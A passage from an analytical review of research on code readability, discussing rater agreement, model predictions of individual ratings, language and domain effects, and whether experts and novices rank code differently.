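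They first asked how well any model could do if it had to give each snippet the same label for every rater. Their ideal model gave each snippet the label that most raters had chosen. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect model. Averaged over the three labels and all the raters, the ideal model's F1 was 0.53 for the nine students and 0.39 for Buse and Weimer's 120 raters. When one of the nine students rated a method unreadable, the model's label matched only 42 percent of the time.

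Existing models were fairly close to this limit. One model, trained on measured features of the code and the other raters' most common labels, scored 0.39 for the nine students and 0.30 for the 120. Finding a better single score for each piece of code can therefore improve results on this task only a little.

Vitale and colleagues then gave GPT-4o three of a person's own ratings as examples and asked it to predict the rest. They chose the three snippets in different ways:

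- the snippets on which other raters disagreed most
- the most disputed snippet that the person had given each label, which would require knowing their ratings in advance
- three snippets at random.

None of these helped enough to beat the feature-based model. For the nine students, the personalised versions all had an average F1 of 0.38, against 0.39. For the 120, they scored 0.34 or 0.35, against 0.37 (on a slightly smaller set of snippets).

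Without the examples, GPT-4o's F1 for the nine students was 0.35, and it called far too many methods neutral. With them, it found more of the methods that people considered readable and fewer of those they considered neutral. This looks more like learning how people use the scale than what kind of code each of them likes.

The failure is weak evidence against taste. Three ratings are very few, especially if each is noisy, and choosing disputed snippets may make this worse. GPT-4o also had no access to the other raters' scores, which the feature-based model had learned from. Vitale and colleagues suggest training a model on everyone's ratings first and then adding examples from one person. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one with 30 or 50 examples per person would be a much stronger test.

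To find out why personalisation had failed, the researchers sampled 384 pairs of ratings from each dataset, each pair being one person's scores for two different snippets. Two researchers independently looked for any rational explanation for the scores, including reasons they disagreed with, and a third settled disputes. They found no rational explanation for 121 pairs (32 percent) in Buse and Weimer's data and 90 pairs (23 percent) in the nine students' data. For example, one person rated a snippet neutral and a very similar one readable.

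These percentages show that error is common, but they don't measure how much of the variation it causes. The snippets in each pair were different, so this was not a true repeat. An unusual preference can be mistaken for a contradiction, and a careless rating can look sensible if something in the code seems to justify it. Vitale and colleagues point out that this noise hardly affects an average but can ruin a model of one person. They recommend collecting more objective data, such as how long people take to read the code.

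A larger dataset leaves the question open. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare pairs of Python solutions to the same problem. The experts answered on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one solution to strongly preferring the other, with no neutral option. On the 442 pairs that differed in readability, two experts' answers were 1.49 points apart on average, compared with an expected 1.94 if all six answers were equally likely. Readability was the least disputed of the four qualities tested. On pairs that differed in how heavily they were commented, the average gap was 1.93, about the same as for random answers.

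However, each pair went to three experts who judged it only once, so we can't separate taste from error here either. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately reported no agreement coefficient because they consider these preferences subjective, which assumes that the disagreement comes from taste. Some experts later returned to explain their choices on pairs where they had only a slight preference. Asking them to rate those pairs again, with their first rating hidden, would have given at least a rough measure of error.

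The researchers also tested a small version of GPT-5. Its answers on readability had almost exactly the same distribution as the experts', but on individual pairs they were 1.56 points from the experts' average. A model can therefore reproduce the overall mix of opinions without being able to predict opinions about a particular pair.

### Two surveys at JetBrains

If people with similar backgrounds have similar tastes, they should agree more with each other than with outsiders. Two studies from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, seem to show that they do.

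In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 390 Java programmers about 120 short programs written by ChatGPT. Each participant rated about seven programs on 12 qualities, such as naming and nesting, and then said whether each program was readable. Alpha for the yes-or-no answers was only 0.14.

In the second study, ten Java developers from JetBrains rated 30 of these programs on a five-point scale. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, reported an intraclass correlation of 0.78, which they call good agreement. They suggest that the developers agreed because they had worked on a shared codebase, though their experience ranged from one or two years to more than ten. The researchers add that missing values may have affected the first result, since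 no participant in that survey rated all the programs.

The contrast may be much smaller than it looks. An intraclass correlation can measure either the agreement between individual raters or the reliability of their average, and the paper does not state which one 0.78 refers to. If it refers to the average of ten developers, the agreement between individual developers is about 0.26 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The table uses the same formula to show all the results on both scales.

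| Ratings | Agreement of single raters | Reliability of a ten-rater average |
|---|---|---|
| 390 programmers | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Ten JetBrains developers, if 0.78 describes the average | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Ten JetBrains developers, if 0.78 describes single raters | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Nine students (He and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The first interpretation seems more likely, because it means the ten developers agreed with each other about as closely as the nine students did, and about as closely as Buse and Weimer's students did. The second would mean the developers agreed far more closely than either group of students.

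On the first reading, the different questions could explain the rest of the gap. A yes-or-no answer loses information, which lowers agreement. If two people's underlying opinions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.26, their yes-or-no answers will correlate at about 0.17 when half the answers are yes, and about 0.14 when 80 percent are. Most answers in the larger survey were probably yes, since a majority of raters called 93 of the 120 programs readable. The underlying level of agreement could therefore be the same in both studies.

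The larger survey also gives little sign that people with similar experience share a taste. If they did, agreement within each group should be clearly higher than agreement overall. Agreement (alpha) was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones, compared with 0.14 for everyone. The figure for beginners is very uncertain, because only 36 people called themselves beginners and they gave about two ratings per program. Still, the pattern fits error, or personal tastes unrelated to experience, better than three groups with their own standards.

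Even when individual voters barely agree, as an alpha of 0.14 indicates, their average vote can be reliable enough for a single score to predict. The programs had a median of 20 votes each, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 20 such votes has a reliability of about 0.77. This is how Wang and Barr's model could predict the share of "readable" votes in this survey fairly well.

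## Does what counts as readable change with the programming language and the domain?

Disagreement between raters would be easier to handle if it depended on something programmers could know in advance, such as the code's language or subject. The largest study of readability ratings compared three languages and several groups of programmers, and people often interpret its results as showing that each language and each group has its own standard.

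### Dorn's study of three languages

For *A General Software Readability Model*, Dorn took 360 code samples from 30 open-source projects, a third each in Java, Python and CUDA, a language derived from C for programming graphics processors. The samples were about 10, 30 or 50 lines long. Dorn cut them at random, so they could begin or end in the middle of a statement, as code does when someone scrolls through a file. The 5,468 participants came from an online programming course and a Reddit forum. Each rated up to 20 samples from 1 to 5, for a total of 76,741 ratings.

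Earlier metrics mostly counted symbols. Dorn added features that describe how code looks on a screen and what its names contain:

- **Visual features** measure how much of the text each highlighting colour covers, such as the share taken up by comments.
- **Structural features** measure how regularly something changes from line to line. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence, such as the indentation of successive lines, into waves of different frequencies. Code that steps in and out in a regular rhythm needs fewer of them.
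- **Alignment features** count places where similar symbols line up in a column.
- **Linguistic features** check whether the parts of a name are English words.

Two samples show that symbol counts can miss what affects readability. One is a series of short Python functions with the same structure and similar names. Two-thirds of its raters gave it a 4 or 5, but it scored 0 percent, the lowest possible, on Buse and Weimer's metric. The other is a piece of CUDA that is mostly commented-out code. Two-thirds of its raters gave it a 1 or 2, but it scored 94 percent, partly because the metric counts comments regardless of their content.

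Dorn's final model uses seven features. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the average ratings, compared with 0.55 for the median participant and 0.31 for Buse and Weimer's published metric. (Predicting an average is again an easier task than the one the participants had.)

Dorn then fitted separate models to parts of the data. The table lists the strongest features in some of them. A minus sign means that more of the feature was associated with lower readability.

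| Ratings used | Strongest features selected |
|---|---|
| All | Line length (−), very long lines (−), area covered by operators (−) |
| Java samples | Changes in whitespace from line to line (−), very long lines (−) |
| Python samples | Identifiers per line (−), parts of names (−) |
| People with 5 years in industry | Very long lines (−), whitespace (−), share of text in comments (+) |
| Students with under a year in industry | Very long lines (−), changes in syntax from line to line (+) |

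Line length was the best predictor of readability overall, but it did not appear in the Python model, where the number of identifiers per line mattered most. Whitespace mattered to people with five years in industry but not to students. More whitespace was associated with lower readability, which is unexpected because programmers usually add space to make code clearer, though the whitespace measure may partly reflect deep indentation.

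Dorn concluded that specific features are rarely universal but "broad concepts are". For example, every model included some measure of structural regularity, and most included the area covered by some colour.

### Different features can give the same ranking

The first half of that conclusion doesn't show that people rank code differently. Long lines tend to contain many identifiers, so line length and identifiers per line both measure how crowded a line is. When two features overlap this much, a small chance difference in the data can determine which one ends up in a model. Suppose one model uses only line length, another uses only identifiers per line, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. If the values are normally distributed, the models put about 86 percent of pairs of snippets in the same order, even though they share no features.

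Line length may be missing from the Python features for an even simpler reason. PEP 8 limits lines to 79 characters, so if most of the Python projects roughly followed it, raters saw few very long lines to dislike.

The second half of the conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. There are so many structural features that a model is likely to include at least one of them whatever people prefer. Changes in syntax from line to line also counted against readability in the overall model but in favour of it in the student model, which suggests that regularity is not a shared standard.

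Groups of readers can also disagree even when the models of their ratings use the same features. Dorn found "a marked degree of consistency" between the model for all ratings of Java and the model for raters with at least a year of Java experience. Both use the number of keywords (reserved words such as `if` and `return`), but with a positive sign in the first and a negative sign in the second. This may reflect a real difference in preference, or it may be a side effect of the second model's other features, two of which also involve keywords.

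### What would show a rank reversal

Comparing the ratings would be more informative than comparing features. In Dorn's data, students and experienced professionals rated the same samples, so we could average each group's ratings of every sample and correlate the two sets of averages.

Noise keeps this correlation below 1 even if the groups agree perfectly. The median participant's correlation of 0.55 with the average implies a correlation of about 0.30 between two participants, as it did for Buse and Weimer's students. With about 60 ratings per sample from the professionals and 44 from the students, the Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.96 and 0.95 for the two groups' averages. Two groups with the same underlying ranking should therefore show a correlation of about √(0.96 × 0.95), or 0.96.

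A correlation of, say, 0.75 would be far too low for noise to explain. Dividing it by 0.96 gives an underlying correlation of 0.78, which would mean that the groups put about 21 percent of pairs in opposite orders. Dorn published the raw ratings, so anyone who has them can do this calculation.

A stricter test uses two versions of the same function. Let d be a group's average rating of version A minus its average rating of version B. An interaction test checks whether d differs between groups. A rank reversal also requires d to be clearly positive in one group and clearly negative in the other. If d is 0.8 for professionals and 0.1 for students, the interaction may be significant, but both groups still rate A higher. Ogenrwot and colleagues found no significant interaction in their string experiment, so the experiment did not meet the first requirement for a rank reversal.

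Neither test works for languages, because the Java and Python samples were different programs. The best substitute is to fit a score on one language and try it on another. Wang and Barr came close by fitting a score's weights mostly on Java and trying it on Dorn's mixed samples, where it had a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings.

There is little data for answering this question more fully. The 656 samples in the benchmark from *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) come from three older datasets, and only Dorn's includes languages other than Java. Dorn's CUDA ratings also come mostly from people with little CUDA experience. Only 181 participants reported more than a year of it, too few for Dorn to work out what CUDA programmers find readable. The datasets contain no R, SQL or Haskell, so we can't use them to test whether the same features matter in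 languages that look very different from Java.

A difference between languages would not refute the claim that readability depends only on the code. A program can identify the language from the code, so a single score could use different weights for Python and Java. The reader's knowledge of the subject is a bigger problem for the claim, because it isn't in the code.

### Knowing the subject

Feitelson separates technical knowledge, such as knowing the programming language, from domain knowledge, which is knowing what the program is for and why. How much of each a reader needs depends on the task. Technical knowledge is enough to fix a crash caused by a missing value, but writing a useful summary of the code also requires domain knowledge.

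Domain knowledge changes how people read code. *Research Report—The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge* describes a study in which 24 professional programmers read programs from familiar and unfamiliar fields. The study used protocol analysis, which usually means recording people as they think aloud. The programmers worked more from the top down in familiar fields, starting with an idea of what the program should do and checking the code against it. In unfamiliar fields, they worked more from the bottom up, piecing together the program's purpose from individual statements.

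Shaft and Vessey (1998), in *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge*, found that some programmers stuck to reading programs from the top down or from the bottom up, whatever the field. Those who switched between the two according to how well they knew the field understood the programs best.

This suggests how a rank reversal could arise. A top-down reader needs cues that bring a known idea to mind, and a standard symbol or technical term may do that fastest. A bottom-up reader has no such idea to recall and may need each step spelled out. But the experiments compared familiar programs with unfamiliar ones, not two versions of the same program, so their results fit a level shift between insiders and outsiders equally well.

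*A randomized controlled trial on the nomenclature of scientific computing* (Kluthe, Stabler and colleagues, 2024) tested how outsiders to a field judge its function names. It gave 118 students, nearly all in computer science, short descriptions of 46 statistical concepts. For each concept, the students divided a pool of points among five candidate names. The descriptive names that the researchers favoured, such as `CompareGroups` for a t-test, received 30 to 32 percent of the points. Textbook terms received 22 or 23 percent, names from Matlab, Python or R 14 to 16 percent, and random strings 5 or 6 percent.

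The researchers admit that they based some names on the descriptions the students saw, which probably helped those names. The students also averaged less than a year of experience in statistics. A statistician might well prefer the textbook term, because there are several ways to compare groups and `CompareGroups` doesn't specify which. Kluthe and colleagues did not test statisticians, so we don't know whether the order would reverse.

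### Single-letter names

One-letter variable names are common, though programmers often learn to avoid them. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues examined 1,000 popular projects in five languages and found that single letters make up 9 to 20 percent of variable names in C, Java and Perl. The letters vary by language. In most of the five, `i` is the most common, but Perl programmers use `v` more, and C programmers often use `p`, probably for "pointer".

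The researchers then asked 56 students to fix a page-long Java function. Eleven of the 17 who saw full names succeeded, compared with 18 of the 21 who saw single letters for the parameters and the most important list. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second task, students had to work out what a short C function did. Seven of 26 succeeded with full names and 8 of 28 with single letters. When the same students compared versions of other functions, 71 to 82 percent preferred the longer names in each comparison.

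These groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and other experiments found one. *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* reports that professional developers looked for defects in code that used words, abbreviations or single letters as names. According to Beniamini and colleagues, the developers understood the code with full words 19 percent faster on average. That experiment shortened every name, whatever the variable was for, whereas the Java task shortened only some.

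Long names help only if they are good. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson had nine professional developers read six methods from real software, with either the original names or meaningless letters. In three of the methods, the letters made no significant difference, because the original names were poor or even misleading.

A letter can also carry meaning by convention. Beniamini and colleagues surveyed programmers about every letter of the alphabet, with about 30 answering for each. Most associated `s` with a string, `t` with time, and `i`, `j` and `k` with loop counters or indexes. At least half associated nothing with some other letters, such as `h`, `q` and `u`.

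Some scientists write their field's conventions into their coding rules. *Guidelines for writing and reviewing software in computer algebra* (2025) recommends keeping common mathematical variable names, such as `f` for a function and `v` for a vector. QuantEcon, an economics project, uses Greek letters in its code, such as `α` and `β` for the parameters of a utility function.

This doesn't mean that scientists like terse code in general. In *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025), Chen, Wong and colleagues surveyed 57 researchers at one university, and 40 of them called short or cryptic names a common problem. Physics students interviewed for *Physics Computational Literacy* (2025) also tried to choose clear names. When professional developers reviewed scientists' code for the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), several thought that the scientists had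 cared less about readability than professionals do. The scientists said that they wanted to write readable code, and one explained that quality was not "on the critical path". They did not claim that their code was clear to other scientists. Much of the scientific code that outsiders find unreadable is probably hard for insiders to read too. The best case for domain conventions is therefore limited to standard symbols in standard formulas.

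### One formula, two readers

Physics textbooks give the root-mean-square speed of the molecules in a gas, which is one kind of average speed, as √(3kT/m). T is the temperature, m is the mass of one molecule, and k is a fixed number called the Boltzmann constant. A programmer could keep the symbols:

```python
def v_rms(T, m):
    return sqrt(3 * k * T / m)
```

Or replace them with descriptions:

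```python
def root_mean_square_speed(temperature_kelvin, molecule_mass_kg):
    return sqrt(3 * BOLTZMANN_CONSTANT * temperature_kelvin / molecule_mass_kg)
```

A physicist is likely to recognise the first version as a whole. Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, saw a similar effect when choosing functions for an experiment. They dropped one that solves quadratic equations because part of it, `b**2 - 4*a*c`, was so "iconic" that it made the function too easy. Recognition also helps with checking. The formulas for the mean speed and the most probable speed are similar, with 8/π and 2 in place of the 3, and a physicist can compare the short line with a textbook symbol by symbol. The long version contains the same information, but the physicist has to translate it back into symbols first.

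The symbols may mislead a web developer. In the survey by Beniamini and colleagues, the most common associations were a loop index for `k`, time for `t` and a counter for `m`, and all three are wrong here. The long version shows which values to pass in and in what units, so the developer can call the function correctly and notice if someone supplies degrees Celsius. But the developer still can't tell whether the 3 should be a 2. *Scientific notations for the digital era* (2016) argues that code review is reliable only if the reviewer is an expert in the domain, and no choice of names would remove the need for that expertise here.

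A single score has to favour one version or treat them as equal. The line with the formula is 30 characters long in the first version and 79 in the second, so a score that penalises line length would favour the physicist's version. The two lines contain the same number of identifiers, so the strongest feature in Dorn's Python model would not distinguish them.

This is a true rank reversal only if the physicist finds the symbols clearer than the long names. If the physicist reads both versions equally well, long names are the better choice for a mixed audience. None of the experiments above gave the same formula in both notations to people inside and outside the field, so the reversal is plausible but unproven.

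A third version might suit both readers by starting the short function with a comment that names the formula and gives the meaning and unit of each symbol. SCICO's *Style Guide*, written for a scientific Python project, takes a similar approach. It tells programmers to avoid single-character names except in mathematical notation, preferably with a reference to the source paper or algorithm if the meaning isn't obvious. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports a related result, that participants understood code better when labels identified the algorithms in it. The physicist could skip the comment and the web developer could read it, so they might both choose this version even if they disagree about the first two.

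## Do experts and novices find different code clear?

Experienced programmers recognise common pieces of code as a whole, much as a physicist takes in a familiar formula. Beginners can't, because they haven't read enough code. Experiments since the early 1980s have shown that experience changes how people read programs. But to judge whether a single standard can suit all readers, we need to know whether experience also changes which of two versions of a program they read better.

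### Plans and rules of discourse

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds of knowledge that novices lack. Experts know "plans", which are standard pieces of code for standard jobs, and "rules of programming discourse", which are the conventions for combining plans into programs.

One of the simplest plans is a counter, a variable that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time a loop runs. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes an experiment in which experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and said what they expected next. An integer named `I` was enough to make them expect a counter and a loop. If they saw it start at 1, they predicted the line that would increase it.

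One rule of discourse is that a variable's name should reflect its function. Another is that programmers shouldn't include code that does nothing. Experts rely on such rules to draw conclusions about code they haven't seen yet. If a program checks whether a number is negative, for example, they infer that the number could be negative, since the check would otherwise be pointless.

Experts can therefore read familiar code in chunks. They remember programs better than novices do, but Détienne notes that this advantage disappears when the lines are out of order. In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (1993), Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz gave 20 professionals and 20 students 15 minutes to study a 135-line program. The students had just finished a first Pascal course. Both groups could label very simple patterns, such as increasing a counter, with professionals averaging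 4.0 out of 4 and students 3.7. On more complex patterns, such as a binary search, the professionals averaged 3.7 and the students 1.7, although the students' courses had covered these operations.

### Code that breaks the rules

If experts depend on plans, unusual code should hurt them most. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested this by removing one line from a program and asking people to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. The program averages the numbers a user types and stops at 99999. Translated from Pascal into Python, the conventional version looks roughly like this:

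```python
total = 0
count = ____
while True:
    number = int(input())
    if number != 99999:
        total = total + number
        count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
        break
print(total / count)
```

The unconventional version is shorter:

```python
total = -99999
count = ____
while True:
    number = int(input())
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
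        break
print(total / count)
```

The missing value in the first version is 0. In the second it is −1, because the loop wrongly includes the final 99999 in both the total and the count, and the unusual starting values cancel out these errors.

The participants had taken at least two semesters of programming. Of the 47 who saw the conventional version, 37 filled in the line correctly. Only 3 of the 44 who saw the unconventional version did. Those 3 took about four minutes on average, while the 37 took a little over two. Standard complexity measures of the time would have rated the unconventional version as easier, because it has fewer lines and symbols and less nesting.

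Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 paper compared levels of experience, unlike that experiment, which had no novices. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, lists the 1984 participants as 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 professionals. The advanced students, who had taken at least three programming courses, did better than the novices on conventional programs, but their scores fell almost to the novices' level on programs that broke the conventions. According to Détienne, experts also tended to fill in the conventional line even where it was wrong.

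Breaking the rules hurt the advanced students more than it hurt the novices, but it didn't make the programs easier for the novices. The conventional version is the better choice for both groups, so the best-known evidence that experts and novices read differently is compatible with a single ranking of code by clarity.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1982), looks more like a reversal. People filled in the line that sets a number before a program takes its square root. Both versions of the program checked for negative numbers, which suggested that the number came from the user. The second version also set the number to 0 at the start, which suggested that the program calculated it. Advanced programmers were faster than novices on the first version but significantly slower on the second, where the two clues conflicted.

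Novices took about the same time on both versions, apparently because they didn't notice the conflict, while advanced programmers were slower on the conflicting one. This changed the order of the groups, but no group did better with the conflicting version, so this too is a difference in the size of an effect. The extra time seems to have helped the advanced programmers, who still chose to read the number from the user, whereas novices did so less often when the clues conflicted.

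Filling in a blank is an unusual test of readability because it measures how well people can guess a line they would normally see. It probably exaggerates how much harder unusual code is to understand. Someone who could see `count = -1` might be puzzled for a while but would know that something odd was happening.

### Predicting what a program prints

Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, avoided this problem by asking people to predict what complete programs would print. The 162 participants had an average of two years' experience with Python, though 94 of them had a year or less. Each participant saw one version of each of ten short programs. The versions differed in small ways, such as spacing or the order of functions.

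Experience usually helped. Each additional year of Python raised the odds of a perfect answer by about 9 percent. But its effect varied from program to program:

| Change to the program | Effect | Role of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Two blank lines before the last line of a loop | 59% misread the loop, compared with 15% without the blank lines | None found |
| Functions defined in a different order from their use | Slower answers | Slowdown shrank with Python experience |
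| Coordinates stored in pairs instead of separate variables | Slower answers | Slowdown shrank with Python experience |
| `+` used to add numbers and then to join text | Slower answers for experienced programmers | Slowdown grew with programming experience |

The blank lines are the clearest example of an effect common to all readers. Python ignores them, but most people thought they marked the end of the loop. Ratings can miss this confusion, since blank lines correlated with higher readability scores in Buse and Weimer's data.

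One program in the study by Hansen and colleagues filters two lists of numbers, prints the filtered lists, and then prints the numbers that the *original* lists have in common. In 22 percent of answers, people compared the filtered lists instead. Experience usually reduces errors, but the odds of this one rose by about 44 percent for each year of Python experience. The researchers suggest that experienced programmers expect later steps to use the results of earlier ones. But people made this mistake with both versions of the program, so it doesn't show that experts and novices would prefer different versions.

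Two other results could be rank reversals if we take the fitted lines literally. Putting the functions out of order slowed a complete beginner by 21 seconds, and this delay shrank by 7.1 seconds with each year of Python experience. It would reach zero after about three years, and people with more experience would be faster with the functions out of order. For coordinates stored in pairs, the delay started at 60.4 seconds and shrank by 34.1 seconds a year, so it would reach zero in less than two years.

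These crossings are poor evidence. Nobody has suggested why shuffling functions would help an expert. The second line also predicts that pairs would save someone with five years of Python 110 seconds, but people finished the program in less than 80 seconds on average. A straight line fitted mostly to beginners clearly doesn't hold for someone that experienced. It is safer to conclude that the things that bother programmers change as they gain experience, and that some of what slows beginners down no longer bothers them.

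### camelCase and underscores

Programmers usually join the words in a name with camelCase (`employeeName`) or underscores (`employee_name`). Many people learn only one style at first, so comparing the two is a good way to test whether training determines what is easy to read.

Research on ordinary text suggests that underscores should have an advantage. *The impact of identifier style on effort and comprehension* (Binkley, Davis and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment in which replacing the spaces between words with letters or digits slowed readers down, but replacing them with shaded boxes, which look a little like underscores, did not.

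Early experiments with names partly confirmed this. As Feitelson recounts, people generally took longer to recognise names in camelCase. But students with more computer science training were faster with camelCase and slower with underscores than students with less, so the gap between the styles was smaller for them. Most of the programmers in that group had trained with camelCase, which suggests that practice can offset much of a style's natural disadvantage. However, practice may not explain the whole pattern, because a later eye-tracking experiment largely repeated the results with people who had trained mainly with underscores.

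Binkley and colleagues brought together five studies, with 150 participants, comparing names written in camelCase with names written with underscores. The tasks ranged from finding a name in a moving cloud of similar ones to reading a function and summarising it aloud. When the task resembled reading prose, the results resembled earlier findings about prose. When it was closer to working with code, the naming style made less difference to experienced programmers, while beginners were more accurate and needed less effort with camelCase.

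Underscores can therefore be better for spotting a name, and camelCase better for beginners working with code. People also don't always prefer the style they trained with. Among those trained with camelCase, 38 percent preferred underscores. Among 15 people trained mostly with underscores, 47 percent preferred underscores and 40 percent preferred camelCase.

None of this shows that experts and novices rank the styles in opposite orders. If experienced programmers can work about equally well with either style, a standard that requires one hinders them little, whichever they prefer.

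### When novices judge expert style

Teachers and style guides encourage beginners to write code as experts do, but beginners often don't. This is weak evidence about what beginners find readable. Wiese, Rafferty and Pyper point out in *Readable vs. Writable code* that students may find their own way easier to read, but they may also not know what experts prefer, or forget to do it.

In *Linking Code Readability, Structure, and Comprehension among Novices*, Wiese, Rafferty and Fox (2019) asked 231 undergraduates questions about code in both expert and non-expert styles. Experts usually prefer one combined condition to several nested `if` statements, for example, but the choice made no significant difference to the novices.

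In *Assessing Python Style Guides*, Roberto and da Costa (2024) tracked the eyes of 32 Brazilian undergraduates who averaged seven months of Python experience. Each student worked out the output of eight short programs, half of which followed one of four rules in PEP 8. Afterwards the students compared the two styles side by side.

| PEP 8 rule | Change in median time when programs followed it | p-value | Style most students preferred |
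|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new line before an operator such as `+`, not after it | −35% | .005 | PEP 8 |
| Put each statement on its own line | −24% | .06 | PEP 8 |
| Write `x*x + y*y`, not `x * x + y * y` | −5% | .63 | The other style (81%) |
| Write `if greeting:`, not `if greeting == True:` | +17% | .05 | PEP 8 |

The first rule is a clear success. With the operators lined up on the left, students also looked back less often. The spacing rule shows opinion without a measurable benefit, because most students disliked the tight spacing but were no slower with it. (Roberto and da Costa conclude that the looser spacing made the code less readable, but none of the differences they measured for that rule was significant.)

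For the last rule, the students preferred the expert version, `if greeting:`, but seem to have taken longer to understand it. Some looked back to check the variable's value, and one said that its meaning was unclear without the comparison. An experienced programmer might well take longer to understand the version with `== True`, because it breaks the rule against code that does nothing and the programmer might stop to wonder why it is there. But the result for novices is borderline and is one of several dozen comparisons in the experiment, and Roberto and da Costa tested no experts.

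More recent experiments often have the same gap. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026), 32 beginners read programs with some of the code either in a separate named method or written out where it was used. Moving code into its own method is standard professional advice, but for simple tasks, such as calculating the area of a square, it made the code harder for these beginners, whose eyes had to jump between the method and the place that called it. Experts might mind this less, since *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) notes that they consistently read code in a less linear order than novices do. But it adds that several studies found different eye movements and no significant difference in speed or accuracy. Without an expert group, we can't tell whether separate methods would have helped experts or just harmed them less.

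### Where performance does reverse

Feitelson's review covers experiments that gave the same pairs of alternatives to people with different levels of skill. They produced three different patterns.

In one study, 74 students ranging from undergraduates to doctoral candidates tried to understand code that researchers had deliberately obscured. The more advanced students did better, but obscuring the code affected everyone in a similar way. In another study, programmers debugged two versions of the same code, one with a loop and one with recursion, where a function calls itself. The less skilled programmers did better with recursion, while the more skilled did equally well with both.

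The third study is the best evidence that the easier design for novices can be the harder one for experts. It compared two designs for the same object-oriented program. In the centralised design, one large component does most of the work. In the delegated design, which software engineers generally consider better, many small components share it. Among the 158 participants, the students and junior developers struggled with the delegated design and did better with the centralised one, while the most experienced developers seemed to need less time with the delegated one.

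This difference is in the design of a whole program, so it doesn't show that experts and novices would disagree about a loop or a variable name. But it fits what we know about plans. Readers who recognise how the small components are arranged can go straight to the relevant one, while others have to trace the program's path through all of them.

Experience may reverse programmers' opinions of code more easily than their performance on it. When programmers rated Python snippets of different lengths, the less experienced found longer code more readable and the more experienced preferred shorter code, even though both groups thought the longer snippets were easier to comprehend. A readability score would therefore favor longer or shorter code depending on which group's ratings it was trained on.

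### Other differences between readers

How much experience matters also depends on why someone is reading the code. In *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck asked advanced students new to object-oriented programming, as well as professionals, either to document a program or to reuse parts of it. Among those who documented it, the students had a worse understanding than the professionals of what the program represented, but no worse an understanding of how its text worked. The students who reused it came to understand what it represented as they worked. Part of the gap between experts and novices may therefore come from what novices try to learn rather than from what the code allows them to learn.

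Comments are one way to serve both experts and novices. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which all participants spent a lot of time on comments, but novices spent significantly more. Experts can skip an explanation that novices need, so adding a comment is less likely than replacing one construct with another to make code clearer for one group but less clear for the other.

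Blind programmers may differ from sighted ones more than experts differ from novices. Many use a screen reader, which turns text into speech or braille. Aligned operators and coloured keywords help little in speech, and a listener can't glance back up the page. Depending on the settings, a screen reader may also speak every underscore in a name. These differences make rank reversals plausible, but the experiments above offer no evidence either way. Oliveira and colleagues also excluded studies focused on programmers with visual impairments or on neurodiverse programmers from their review.

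A long descriptive name helps only readers who know the words in it, and a programmer who reads little English might do better with a standard symbol. The participants in Roberto and da Costa's experiment spoke Brazilian Portuguese, but there was no comparison group of native English speakers, so the experiment can't show whether fluency changes which style is clearer.

### How widely professionals share their expectations

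Someone who believes in a universal standard can accept that expectations are learned but argue that professionals have mostly learned the same ones. The early experiments support this. Soloway and Ehrlich found that novices' answers to the fill-in-the-blank problems varied widely, while advanced programmers' answers were fairly consistent. If experience makes programmers' expectations more alike, a standard based on experienced readers could work for most professional programmers.

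Such a standard could be computed from the code alone. A score like Wang and Barr's, which penalises surprising constants, would probably be worse for code that starts a total at −99999, but counting lines and symbols would not reveal the problem.

The reply is strongest for conventions that nearly all programmers meet, such as starting a counter at 0, and weaker for everything else. Soloway and colleagues judged what was typical from their own teaching, Pascal textbooks and articles on good style, and students who learn from similar material will form similar expectations. Working programmers have more varied backgrounds. The engineers recruited by Arvan and colleagues often contradicted each other before they discussed their rankings, although some of that may have been noise.

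A standard based on professionals can also take beginners into account. Where experienced programmers do equally well with two versions, as they did with loops and recursion, the standard can recommend the one beginners find easier. It has to put one group first only where each does better with a different version, as with the centralised and delegated designs.

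## Do a project's own conventions make code easier to understand?

Professionals learn many of their expectations from the repositories they work in, so new code that follows the same conventions should be easier for them to read. Teams behave as if it is. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) found in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* that about a third of code reviews included feedback about following conventions. But hardly anyone has tested whether conventions help people understand code. Most of the evidence is about which changes maintainers accept into a repository.

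### Three kinds of convention

Allamanis and colleagues borrow a definition of a convention as "an equilibrium that everyone expects" in situations that have more than one. Driving on the left is an example, since driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did it. Some coding conventions are written rules and others are unwritten habits. They also differ in how easily a tool can check them:

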